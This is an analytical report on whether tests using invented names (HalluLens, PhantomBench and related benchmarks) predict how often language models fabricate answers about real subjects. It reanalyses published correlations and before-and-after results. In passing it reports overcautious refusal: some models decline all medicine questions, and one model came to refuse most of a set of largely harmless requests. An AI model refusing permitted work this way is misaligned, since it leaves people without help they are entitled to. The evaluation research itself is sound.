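# Whether tests with invented names predict fabrication on real user questions

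## What the test measures and what it would mean for it to predict

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state specific details that neither their training nor any source supports, such as a birthday, a court ruling or the findings of a nonexistent paper. Most of the research literature calls this hallucination; fabrication is a plainer word. One common way to measure it is a fictitious-entity probe, which tests a model with questions about things that do not exist. An evaluator makes up, for example, a species, a festival or a brand of printer and asks the model to describe it. The result is the false acceptance rate, the share of these questions that the model answers as if the thing existed.

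Users mostly ask about things that exist. Some of those things are obscure, like a paper with a dozen citations, and some users want references as well as facts. The probe is interesting mainly because a low score might mean that a model also avoids making up answers to these questions when it doesn't know them. No published study appears to compare probe scores with fabrication rates in deployment, when actual users put questions to a released model, so the evidence has to come from studies that test part of this connection.

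### How the probe works

A compact example comes from Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, a collection of more than 60,000 invented terms and names. They asked several models for the location of an event called the "Delta Air train crash". No such event took place; their software builds names by recombining pieces of real ones. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York, and added that people also know it as the "North Tarrytown train disaster". That is a fabrication. Qwen 3 8B, a small Chinese model, replied that there did not appear to be a well-documented event of that name. That is an abstention: the model declined to give the requested details. (Qwen then went on to invent a story about a Delta plane and a derailment near Atlanta's airport. The scoring ignores this, because it records only whether a reply abstains.)

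Evaluators like the probe because it is easy to score. An invented crash has no location, so any location given is wrong and no answer key is needed. The scorer only has to judge whether the reply abstained, which a second language model can do for tens of thousands of replies. Checking answers about real things is far slower. For *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of legal, medical, research and coding questions, two postgraduates took around ten hours to check a little over 120 claims in ten answers to research questions. Invented names are also easy to replace. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) generates new ones for each evaluation so that the questions cannot leak into training data.

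Invented names also give the evaluator control over what the model has seen. An evaluator who picks an obscure real town cannot establish whether the training data mentioned it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as its reason for using synthetic cities and drugs. Their names were generated from the letter-pair statistics of real ones, then checked against databases and the web. Even so, non-existence is hard to prove. Jung and Gonen treat a name as invented if it never occurs in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. When they searched the web for a subset of the names, 4.6% appeared to be real, though dropping them did not change the findings.

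The wording of the question affects the score. Models fabricate more often when asked a presupposing question, which takes the existence of its subject for granted ("Where did X take place?"), than when asked a question that invites doubt ("Does X exist?"). Because the probe measures only false acceptance, a model that replied "I don't know" to every question would score perfectly and be useless. A false acceptance rate therefore means little without the false refusal rate, which is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains.

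### Four things "predicts" can mean

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 31.2% compared the results with a more realistic setting. One thing the review looked for was predictive validity, which is how well a test score forecasts the outcome it is meant to stand for. For the probe, predictive validity could mean any of four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

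- The probe ranks models correctly. If one model accepts fewer invented names than another, it also fabricates less in use. Someone choosing between two models needs only this. Testing it takes both measurements on the same models, and enough models for a rank correlation to mean something. They should also be of similar quality, since a spread from very weak to very strong models will produce a correlation between almost any two tests.
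- The probe gives the right level. A false acceptance rate of 10% would then mean fabrication in about 10% of real answers, or in some other share that a known conversion yields. A hospital that has to decide whether an error rate is tolerable needs this claim. The evidence would be a representative sample of real queries, with somebody checking the answers. A probe can rank models perfectly and still miss the level by a factor of ten.
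- A change in the score forecasts a change in deployment. This is what a developer relies on when using the probe to steer training. A correlation across models cannot establish it: taller people tend to weigh more, and nobody grows taller by gaining weight. It takes one model measured before and after an intervention, on the probe and on real questions. Training aimed at the probe itself is the obvious danger, a case of what Bang and colleagues call Goodhart's law, where developers optimise for the benchmark and lose the thing it stood for.
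- The probe identifies which questions will fail. If a model invents places for made-up events but declines to invent dates, the same should hold for real events it knows little about. The test here is matched pairs, with the same question template filled once with an invented name and once with a real one.

### From a probe score to a rate in use

How much a probe result matters to users depends on what they ask. The overall rate is a weighted sum:

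deployment fabrication rate = sum over query types of (share of queries × fabrication rate on that type)

The formula above is true by arithmetic and does not depend on the probe. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer-grained version, in which the error rate is the sum of μ(c) × p̂(r | c) over every pair of a prompt c and a wrong response r. μ(c) is the probability that prompt c comes up, and p̂(r | c) is the probability that the model answers it with r. Grouping the prompts by type gives the formula above, provided that the rate for each type is an average over its prompts, weighted by how often users send each one. A rate measured on little-known paintings therefore cannot be used as the rate for little-known medicines.

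The following example is hypothetical. Real shares would have to come from records of what users ask. The last three columns give each type's contribution to the total, in percentage points.

| Query type | Share of queries | Fabrication rate | At the start | Only the probe rate falls, to 5% | Obscure entities improve in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 1% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
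| Obscure real entities | 15% | 30% | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0.56 |
| Well-documented subjects | 80% | 3% | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Requests for sources | 4% | 25% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | 100% | | 8.3% | 7.95% | 4.0% |

Suppose a developer retrains the model until its false acceptance rate drops from 40% to 5%. If nothing else changes, the total fabrication rate falls from 8.3% to 7.95%, too little for any user to notice. Even a perfect probe score would only bring it to 7.9%, because so few queries concern invented things. If fabrication on obscure entities falls in the same proportion as the false acceptance rate, from 30% to 3.75%, the total drops to 4.0%, less than half its starting value. If only part of the improvement carries over, each tenth that reaches obscure entities takes about another 0.4 points off the total. The developer sees the same probe result in all these cases, and the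 dispute is over which one happens.

### Why models guess

Both sides of that dispute can draw on an argument about incentives that Kalai and colleagues made in 2025. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Students graded this way guess rather than leave blanks, and so will a model that developers tune and select for its score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of guessing a birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, whereas "I don't know" has none. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore score higher on accuracy than an otherwise identical model that always signals its uncertainty and never fabricates. Of the ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and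 the tenth gave partial credit. Adding a few tests that reward abstention, including the probe, may therefore achieve little while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

Their remedy is to charge for mistakes and to state the charge in the question. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and an abstention scores zero, then an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

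which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of t = 0.75, for instance, a mistake costs three points and guessing pays only above 75% confidence. Ordinary accuracy scoring is the case t = 0, where any chance at all of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

This shows the best strategy under a given scoring rule, but it does not by itself show that training has instilled that strategy in any particular model. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports a test of a real system, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the model got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. When it was told that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, abstentions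 fell to 1.5%, correct answers rose to 21.8%, and wrong answers rose to 76.7%.

The model had the same knowledge in both runs, but it was more willing to answer without knowledge in one of them, which more than tripled the error rate. About 62% of the questions went from declined to answered, and the share of questions answered correctly rose by about 6 points, so roughly one in ten of the extra guesses was right.

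### Two readings of a low score

One view is that the probe measures this readiness. A model that lacks the facts about an obscure disease is in much the same situation as one that lacks the facts about an invented disease, so whatever disposition training has left should show in both cases. Jung and Gonen make this case most clearly. They argue that fabrication is most likely on rare and specialised subjects, and most harmful there in medicine or law, but that a reliable answer key for these subjects is often unavailable at scale. Invented concepts avoid this problem. Jung and Gonen compared how models abstain on invented, rare and common concepts, and they conclude that invented concepts can serve as a practical proxy for rare ones. The incentive argument fits this view well, since scoring that rewards guessing does so on every subject where the model is unsure. On this view, the hypothetical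 developer above can expect something near 4.0%.

The opposing view is that the probe measures little more than whether a model recognises an unfamiliar name. An odd-looking name would then be a refusal cue, triggering abstention whether or not the model knows the answer. Fan and colleagues offer a reason to expect this. To explain their results, they hypothesise that an invented item typically has no consistent footprint in the training data, while an obscure real one has often left some traces. Those traces would put the model in a "dangerous middle zone", where it has a small chance of being right and so an incentive to guess. They still describe questions about non-existent things as a "clean test" of whether a model keeps to what it has learned. OpenAI makes a related point. A small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has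 to judge how confident to be. If invented names are the easy case, the developer should expect something close to 7.95%.

Suppose a model abstains whenever its confidence is below some value of t, the threshold in the formula. Its confidence in any answer about an invented name that matches nothing it has learned should be close to zero. For an obscure real subject, its confidence might be closer to the one in ten from the SimpleQA experiment. A model with a threshold of 0.02 would then abstain on the invented name but guess about the real subject, while a model with a threshold of 0.5 would abstain on both. Both models would get the same excellent score on the invented-name test, but the first would still fabricate answers about obscure real subjects.

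That argument assumes a large gap in confidence between the two cases, but the gap may be small. "Delta Air train crash" consists entirely of familiar parts, and a model may well rate it about as plausible as a real accident that made the local news once. A string of odd syllables is much easier to reject. The more closely an evaluator's invented names resemble obscure real ones, the smaller the gap should be and the more weight a low score should carry.

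## HalluLens: thirteen models on invented names and on Wikipedia facts

*HalluLens* (Bang and colleagues, April 2025) reports how 13 models each scored on one test with invented names and two tests on subjects with Wikipedia pages. These scores allow a first check of whether the invented-name probe ranks models correctly.

### The three tasks

The invented-name test, NonExistentRefusal, has two parts. MixedEntities swaps words between the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, which produces invented animals such as "Penapis lusitanica". It has 2,000 names for each of the four groups, and a lookup in the source databases confirms that none is real. GeneratedEntities uses language models to generate names of businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Because models often recognise their own inventions as fake, Bang and colleagues had two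 models propose names and a third combine them, with Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo alternating in these roles. They checked the names with a web search and ended up with 1,950. The headline score is the plain average of the two parts, so the smaller set counts as much as the larger one.

Each question uses one of ten wordings to ask the model to describe the named thing. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, then judges whether the reply treats the thing as real. Its verdicts matched those of human raters 94.77% of the time. Even a cautious reply counts as a false acceptance if it treats the thing as real. One Claude model described a nonexistent plant, "Koponeniella brandegeei", as a flowering plant native to Mexico and added that it couldn't confidently say more. This counts as a false acceptance, as a long invented description would.

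PreciseWikiQA consists of 5,000 short factual questions, such as who relieved General MacArthur in April 1951. A language model writes each question from one section of a Wikipedia page and writes the answer in a separate step. Bang and colleagues checked a subset of these answers and found 97.2% correct. They took 500 pages from each of ten difficulty levels, based on how central a page is in Wikipedia's network of links, so the questions range from famous subjects to obscure ones. The judge was 96.67% accurate at spotting abstentions and 95.56% accurate at marking answers.

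LongWiki has 250 prompts that call for at least a paragraph, such as one about the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. Llama 3.1 405B splits each reply into separate claims and checks each one against the five most relevant Wikipedia passages. Precision is the share of claims that those passages support. A second measure compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32, so that a model cannot do well by writing one safe sentence. Bang and colleagues left out the five most obscure levels because too many refusals would have left them little text to score.

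### Do the scores line up?

PreciseWikiQA's hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model tried to answer. A user cares about the share of all questions that end in a made-up answer, which is

fabrication on real questions = (1 − false refusal rate) × error rate when answering

Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 63.64% of the questions and got 51.30% of the others wrong, so its fabrication rate is 0.3636 × 51.30%, or 18.7%. Subtracting its refusals and its correct answers (17.71%) from 100% gives the same figure. Some of these errors will be falsehoods the model learned in training, which can't be separated from inventions using these scores.

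The fabrication column below and all the correlations based on it are this report's own calculations. The other columns come from Bang and colleagues. All figures are percentages, and the models are listed by probe score, best first.

| Model | Invented names accepted | Real questions refused | Wrong when answering | Fabrication on real questions | LongWiki precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9 | 56.8 | 26.8 | 11.6 | 56.9 |
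| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 83.1 | 48.4 | 8.2 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0 | 52.0 | 37.3 | 17.9 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.6 | 15.9 | 78.1 | 65.6 | 52.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.9 | 56.7 | 56.2 | 24.4 | 57.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.8 | 63.6 | 51.3 | 18.7 | 65.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.1 | 22.9 | 76.0 | 58.6 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 | 40.1 | 52.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.0 | 19.2 | 68.3 | 55.2 | 51.6 |
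| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 4.1 | 45.2 | 43.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.4 | 13.9 | 85.2 | 73.4 | 44.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 83.5 | 1.1 | 75.5 | 74.7 | 38.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4 | 7.8 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 39.5 |

Across the 13 models, the correlation between false acceptance and fabrication on real questions is 0.77, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Removing the two Mistral models, whose scores on the probe are far from the others, lowers the correlation to 0.69, so they don't produce the result by themselves. In 66 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that accepts fewer invented names also fabricates less on real questions.

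This is decent support for using the probe to rank models, though the sample is small. The 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, and it is probably too narrow because it treats the models as independent when they come from only six families.

LongWiki gives a much weaker result. If false acceptance strongly predicted fabrication here, it would have a strong negative correlation with precision. The correlation is −0.49 across all 13 models but +0.11 without the two Mistral models, so two weak models account for the whole negative relationship. LongWiki's design probably explains part of this. It leaves out the obscure subjects where a model would have most reason to abstain, and 11 of the 13 models refused fewer than 9% of the prompts. Abstaining can therefore do little to raise precision, and a model's knowledge matters more.

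### Qwen and Claude in the wrong order

Qwen2.5 14B does better than Claude 3 Haiku on the probe, accepting 29.6% of invented names against Haiku's 39.8%, but on real questions it fabricates 65.6% of the time against Haiku's 18.7%. Knowledge explains almost none of this gap, since Qwen answers 18.4% of the questions correctly and Haiku 17.7%. On the rest, Haiku mostly declines to answer, while Qwen mostly guesses. Qwen2.5 14B is an unusually bad case for the probe and appears in six of the 12 pairs of models that the probe ranks in the wrong order.

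The invented-name test is worse at predicting how much a model fabricates. Five models (Claude 3 Haiku, both Gemmas, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o) are practically indistinguishable on it, accepting between 39.8% and 42.3% of invented names, but their fabrication rates on real questions range from 18.7% to 58.6%. A straight line fitted to all 13 models typically misses a model's fabrication rate by about 17 percentage points.

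Haiku owes its poor probe score to one half of the test. It accepts 69.1% of the mixed species and medicine names, more than any model outside the Mistral family, but only 10.4% of the generated businesses, events and products. On the generated names it does slightly better than Qwen2.5 14B, at 11.2%. Every one of the 13 models accepts fewer generated names than mixed ones, and the averages are 24% and 58%. (The discussion in the paper has this the wrong way round, describing false acceptance as generally higher on GeneratedEntities, but its table is clear.)

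Bang and colleagues compared the order of the models in the two halves using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order. They got 0.59, which they regard as strong consistency, but it means that 16 of the 78 pairs, or roughly one in five, are in opposite order in the two halves. The same team wrote both halves and used the same judge and question wordings, so the names and their subject areas are the only large difference. If that difference reorders a fifth of the pairs, an evaluator should not expect either half to order models reliably on less similar material, such as real user questions.

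The choice of invented names affects the result here too. GeneratedEntities alone puts 72 of the 78 pairs of models in the same order as fabrication on real questions (tau 0.85), compared with 56 pairs for MixedEntities (tau 0.44). Without the Mistral models, the ordinary correlations are 0.82 for GeneratedEntities and 0.56 for MixedEntities. With so few models, the difference might be luck, but a plausible explanation is that models handle questions about species and medicines differently from other questions. Bang and colleagues noticed that the Gemma models decline to discuss nonexistent medicines because they decline to discuss any medicines, and that Claude had particular trouble with the names of plants and bacteria.

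### The part that refusal explains

Llama 3.1 8B has the second-best probe score and the lowest fabrication rate on real questions, so it contributes heavily to the correlation. But it abstains on most questions of both kinds, 86.8% of those about invented names and 83.1% of those about real subjects. This is the main reason its probe score is good, and it also keeps its fabrication rate low. Llama 3.1 405B separates the two cases far better, abstaining on 93.1% of invented names and 56.8% of real questions. GPT-4o abstains on 57.7% of invented names and 4.1% of real questions.

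A general readiness to refuse will lower both rates, whether or not the model can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Among the 13 models, false acceptance on the probe correlates at −0.70 with false refusal on real questions. If we hold the false refusal rate constant, to compare models as though they were equally inclined to refuse, the correlation between false acceptance and fabrication drops from 0.77 to about 0.45. With 13 models, the interval around that estimate runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so there may be no remaining correlation.

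That adjustment is probably too harsh. The false refusal rate is one of the two factors in the formula for fabrication, so holding it constant removes much of what the probe is supposed to predict. Bang and colleagues also count every refusal as a mistake because they assume the models trained on Wikipedia, but an 8-billion-parameter model will have retained only some of it, so some of these refusals occur because the model doesn't know the answer. The probe also correlates with errors on the questions that models did answer, at 0.68, or 0.64 without Mistral. Refusals don't enter that figure directly, although a model that declines the hard questions will make fewer errors on the ones it attempts.

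It makes no difference to a user why a model rarely fabricates. If a model refuses invented names and real questions out of the same caution, the test with invented names will correctly predict fabrication on real questions for as long as that caution applies to both. But an evaluator can't then conclude from a low fabrication score that the model can distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't.

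*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with no invented names, shows how much refusal alone can change a model's hallucination rate. It asked 25 models for an overview of randomly chosen real people, businesses, paintings and other subjects, plus three specific facts about each. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave an account that fitted the subject 38.8% of the time. But Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained much more often. The same two models are 50 points apart on PreciseWikiQA, in the same direction.

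### Newer models on the same tasks

The 13 models all date from 2024. Two groups have since run the HalluLens tasks on other models, and their results are less favourable to the invented-name test. Neither group tested the strongest current systems, and both used different judges from the 2025 paper, so their rates are not directly comparable with its rates.

*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) tests whether diffusion language models, which fill in a whole passage over repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right, hallucinate more than ordinary ones. Its version of the probe has 2,000 mixed species and medicine names and no businesses or events. For the seven instruction-trained models, the formula above gives fabrication rates of 71% to 89% on real questions, while false acceptance ranges from 39% to 96%. The correlation between the two is −0.35, whereas it would be positive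 if false acceptance predicted fabrication. Seven weak models with similar fabrication rates are not much evidence about a correlation, but some of them are closely related, and comparing those is more informative.

LLaDA2.0-mini is a diffusion model built from the weights of an ordinary model, Ling-mini-2.0. It accepts 39% of the invented names, while Ling-mini accepts 80%. On real questions they fabricate at almost the same rate, 85% and 86%. Guo and Tan found that LLaDA2.0-mini relies on stock phrases when it refuses. It used "As of now, there is no..." in 564 of its 1,215 refusals, while Ling-mini used no phrase as many as 100 times. They could not tell whether LLaDA2.0-mini is better at judging its own uncertainty or simply learned a stronger bias towards refusing. The rates on real questions make the second explanation more likely, since better judgement should have reduced fabrication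 there too.

Dream-7B, which started from the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, also fabricates less often than Qwen on the probe (48% against 80%), but it fabricates more often on real questions (83% against 71%). Many of its successes on the probe are a standard reply that it cannot give information on medications. Guo and Tan treat these as false positives caused by an oversensitive safety filter, since the model would presumably give the same reply about a real medicine such as aspirin.

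The more important result is in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report for the second release of an open model family from the Swiss AI Initiative. It gives HalluLens scores for the old and new releases at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which is close to the before-and-after comparison a developer needs. The acceptance rates in the table are 100% minus the published abstention rates.

| Measure (%) | 8B, old | 8B, new | 70B, old | 70B, new |
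|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated names accepted | 73.0 | 12.9 | 38.5 | 12.1 |
| Mixed names accepted | 81.5 | 61.8 | 84.3 | 71.0 |
| Fabrication on real questions | 71.9 | 71.5 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| Real questions refused | 9.4 | 13.3 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| Real questions answered correctly | 18.8 | 15.2 | 27.4 | 23.3 |
| LongWiki precision | 25.5 | 33.2 | 31.1 | 35.9 |

The smaller model went from accepting nearly three-quarters of the generated names to about one in eight, but its fabrication rate on real questions did not change. The larger model improved on both kinds of invented name, yet its fabrication rate on real questions rose by 5.6 points. The choice of judge is unlikely to explain that increase, since a second judge changed the rates by two points at most. This is what one would expect if getting better at rejecting invented names barely reduces fabrication on short factual questions.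 The pattern appears even with the generated names, which had looked like the better predictor among the 2024 models.

The comparison is confounded because the developers made many other changes between releases, including further pretraining, images and audio, and several new stages of alignment training. Both new models also answered fewer PreciseWikiQA questions correctly, by about four points, and this loss of knowledge could hide an improvement in caution. But greater caution would appear as more refusals on questions a model can't answer. Among the real questions each model didn't get right, the share it refused rose from 12% to 16% for the 8B model and fell from 26% to 22% for the 70B model.

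Long answers did improve. Precision rose at both sizes, and the 8B model now abstains on 27% of LongWiki prompts, up from 2%. So some improvement carried over to long answers, even though results on that task were least related to the probe in the 2024 models. A developer relying on the 2025 correlations would have expected the gains in short answers.

Apertus also casts doubt on the idea that models have a single general tendency to refuse. The developers check for excessive caution with a set of requests that are mostly harmless, though some merit refusal. During post-training of the new 8B model, refusals on this set rose from 3.6% to 81.5%. The finished model declines most of these requests and most of the invented names, yet it still attempts 87% of factual questions about real subjects and gets most of them wrong. Among the 2024 models, by contrast, those that refused invented names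 more often also tended to refuse real questions more often, which is a large part of why the probe predicted as well as it did.

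## PhantomBench: invented concepts as a stand-in for rare real ones

The real questions in HalluLens cover both famous and obscure subjects. The strongest published claim for the probe is only about obscure ones. Jung and Gonen conclude that a model's behaviour on invented concepts is a "reliable proxy" for its behaviour on rare real ones.

### From real parts to invented concepts

PhantomBench starts from real names in 17 categories, such as diseases, legal terms, festivals, elections and accidents. To invent a term, the software cuts words at common prefixes and suffixes and joins the front of one to the back of another. It then replaces half the words of a real term with words from a pool that includes these blends. To invent an entity, it takes a recurring pattern from real names, such as "Methods in", and attaches a phrase from elsewhere, which gives "Methods in Intelligent Human".

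This produced 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen removed the 31,001 (28%) that had exact matches in Dolma, a public collection of training text with about 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Of those removed, 5,549 occur more than a thousand times in Dolma, so recombining real parts quite often yields something real. Jung and Gonen then thinned out overused patterns, which left 62,411 concepts.

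An exact search misses near variants. "Vibratory coefficients" passed even though "vibration coefficients" occurs in Dolma. Jung and Gonen had another model suggest variants for a sample of 2,260 concepts and found at least one in the corpus for 156 of them (6.9%). Removing those 156 concepts changed each fabrication rate by at most 1.7 percentage points, so the missed variants have little effect on the results.

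It is less clear how closely the invented names resemble rare real ones. In a small study, human raters found rare real entities more specific than invented ones (average ratings of 3.62 and 2.64), but they hardly agreed on how plausible the terms looked. All seven open models tested for this fabricated more often about invented names that looked more natural, although the correlation is only about 0.2, so more realistic inventions would probably raise fabrication rates somewhat.

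### The comparison with rare and common concepts

Jung and Gonen compared about 1,000 invented terms and 1,200 invented entities with similar numbers of real ones. They classed a real concept as rare if it had at most 15 matches in Dolma and common if it had at least 500. They tested six small open models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OLMo-7B, an open model trained on Dolma. The Dolma counts describe what OLMo-7B saw in training, but they are an estimate for the other seven models.

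Each model answered four types of question: whether the concept exists, what it means, and what date and place belong to it. With two datasets (terms and entities) and eight models, that makes 64 settings. Each setting yields an abstention rate for invented, rare and common concepts. The rates for invented and rare concepts correlate at 0.777, and those for invented and common concepts at only 0.306. (An earlier version of the paper gave 0.755 and 0.322.)

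Jung and Gonen also looked at how the models abstain. A second model sorted the abstentions into five kinds: admitting uncertainty, suggesting that the name is a typo for something else, asking for context, guessing from the parts of the name, and declining to give the detail while treating the concept as real. They then measured how far apart two such distributions are with the total variation distance:

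distance(p, q) = ½ × sum over the five kinds k of |p(k) − q(k)|

Here p(k) is the share of abstentions of kind k for one group of concepts, and q(k) is the share for the other. Suppose 60% of a model's abstentions on invented concepts are admissions of uncertainty and 40% are requests for context, while its abstentions on rare concepts are split evenly between the two kinds. The distance is then ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so one in ten abstentions in one group would have to change kind for the two groups to match.

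Across the eight models, the median distance is 0.09 between invented and rare concepts and 0.43 between invented and common ones. Invented concepts are closer to rare ones than to common ones for every model, and the gap remains when the concepts are resampled. The labels are noisy. The judge agrees with humans only moderately, though about as well as humans agree with each other. Random labelling errors would tend to make all the distributions look alike, so they can't easily explain why common concepts differ from the other two groups.

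This second result is useful because it compares each model with itself, so one unusual model can't produce it. But it covers only replies in which the model abstained, so a model that abstained on 90% of invented concepts and 10% of rare ones could still have a distance of zero.

### Sixty-four settings but only eight models

The correlation of 0.777 is harder to interpret because the 64 settings are not independent. Each model appears eight times and each type of question 16 times. If models abstained less often on questions about meaning than on questions about existence for every kind of concept, that alone would raise the correlation.

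The published rates on invented concepts allow a partial check for seven of the eight models (all but OLMo-7B). Differences between models account for 81% of the variation across their 56 settings, and question type accounts for 8%. Question type can therefore contribute at most the square root of 0.08, or about 0.28, to the correlation with rates on real concepts, whatever those rates are. It is unlikely to be the main source of the 0.777 correlation, most of which probably comes from differences between models.

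That is useful for ranking models, but it leaves a much smaller sample. A correlation of 0.777 would have a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 0.86 with 64 independent observations, but about 0.16 to 0.96 with eight.

Gemma 3 12B is also far from the rest of the eight models. It fabricates on 71% of these invented concepts on average, compared with 35% for Mistral 7B and 8% to 28% for the other five. Without it, the variance in the rates falls by about two-thirds. One outlier like this can produce a high correlation even when the other models show little relationship, as the two Mistral models did on HalluLens's long answers. Jung and Gonen don't publish each model's rates on rare concepts, so readers can't recalculate the correlation with Gemma 3 12B excluded, or across models for one type of question.

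Models can also differ widely in how readily they abstain, for reasons unrelated to what they know. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight current models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, with abstaining as an option. When the correct answer was among the choices, abstention ranged from 0% to 63%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 points on average. Across those models, abstention rates on the answerable and unanswerable versions must correlate almost perfectly, even though removing the correct answer barely changed any model's behavior.

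PhantomBench's results count against this objection. If a general habit of abstaining explained everything, abstention on common concepts would track abstention on invented ones as closely as abstention on rare concepts does, but the correlation is 0.306 rather than 0.777. Part of the difference may arise because most models rarely abstain on common concepts, which leaves less variation to correlate. Still, the difference and the distances together are reasonable evidence that models treat very rare concepts more like invented ones than like familiar ones.

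### Abstention rates are not fabrication rates

Jung and Gonen compare how often models abstain on invented concepts with how often they abstain on rare real ones, but they do not check whether the answers about rare concepts are true. Any answer about an invented concept is a fabrication, whereas a model that answers a question about a rare disease may be right.

For short factual questions this gap probably matters little, because models usually answer questions about rare subjects incorrectly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divided the subjects of its questions into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the least-viewed group, only 5% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers were factual. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked models about Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities. Gemma-4-12B declined many of these questions, but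 when it did answer about a real subject, it was wrong about 90% of the time. If nearly every answer about a rare subject is wrong, the share of questions answered is close to the fabrication rate.

Two of PhantomBench's question types are exceptions. One asks whether a concept exists. Answering "yes" is correct for a rare disease but false for an invented one, so in these 16 of the 64 settings, a model that abstains on the rare concept withholds a true answer. The other asks what a concept means. The problem is milder there, because a model can often work out the rough meaning of a rare medical term from its Latin or Greek parts. A correlation restricted to questions about dates and places, with the answers scored, would be better evidence about fabrication.

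The correlation also doesn't show that models abstain equally often on rare and invented concepts, and if the rates differ, which one is higher may vary. In Brzezinka's test, Gemma-4-12B refused questions about 81% of obscure real athletes and 64% of invented ones. With 42 athletes in each group, that difference could be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from Fan and colleagues' finding that models abstain less on obscure real items than on invented ones.

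The cut-offs for rarity also limit the claim. Fifteen matches in 2.6 trillion tokens is very close to none, so some similarity to invented concepts is unsurprising. Jung and Gonen left out concepts with 16 to 499 matches, a range that may include many of the things users consider obscure. Models are also likely to have partial knowledge of concepts in that range, and Fan and colleagues suspect that partial knowledge leads models to guess.

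The comparison doesn't cover law because none of the legal terms was rare enough to qualify, although Jung and Gonen think law is one of the fields where a proxy would be most valuable. They report that SaulLM 7B, a model specialised for legal work, fabricates on 90% of invented legal terms, against 64% for the general Mistral model they compare it with. If the proxy holds in law, a lawyer should expect SaulLM to fabricate more about rare doctrines than the general model does. PhantomBench provides no direct evidence of this, but its results are a reason to test it.

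### Four models on other tests

Four of the PhantomBench models also appear in HalluLens, so their scores can be compared with fabrication on real questions. The PhantomBench column averages the four question types over the full collection. The last column comes from Robertson and colleagues, who asked about randomly chosen real subjects. All figures are percentages.

| Model | PhantomBench, invented | HalluLens, invented | HalluLens, short real questions | Robertson and colleagues, real subjects |
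|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3 | 13.2 | 8.2 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.1 | 49.4 | 73.4 | not available |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.5 | 40.1 | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.9 | 86.4 | 74.9 | not available |

PhantomBench ranks five of the six pairs of models in the same order as HalluLens's real questions. But Qwen2.5 7B scores within two points of Llama 3.1 8B on PhantomBench, even though Qwen fabricates about nine times as often on the real questions. HalluLens's own probe is a better warning sign, because Qwen accepts almost half the invented names in it.

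The real questions here aren't limited to rare subjects, so Qwen's result doesn't refute the proxy claim as Jung and Gonen state it. A model might abstain on both invented and very rare names because it recognises neither, but guess freely about the details of subjects it does recognise. Qwen's scores fit that pattern, and its 9.1% would be a very poor forecast for factual questions in general.

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B also have different fabrication rates on the two tests. Both fabricate roughly four times as often on Robertson and colleagues' real subjects as on PhantomBench, but two models are too few to derive a factor for converting one rate to the other.

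In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) made a larger comparison of the same sort for programming. They gave 17 open models 270 requests that nobody can satisfy, many of them naming software packages that don't exist, and 91 closely matched requests that have a solution. They found that fabrication rates on the two sets correlate at 0.64 across models, and concluded that the impossible requests measure a general disposition to fabricate.

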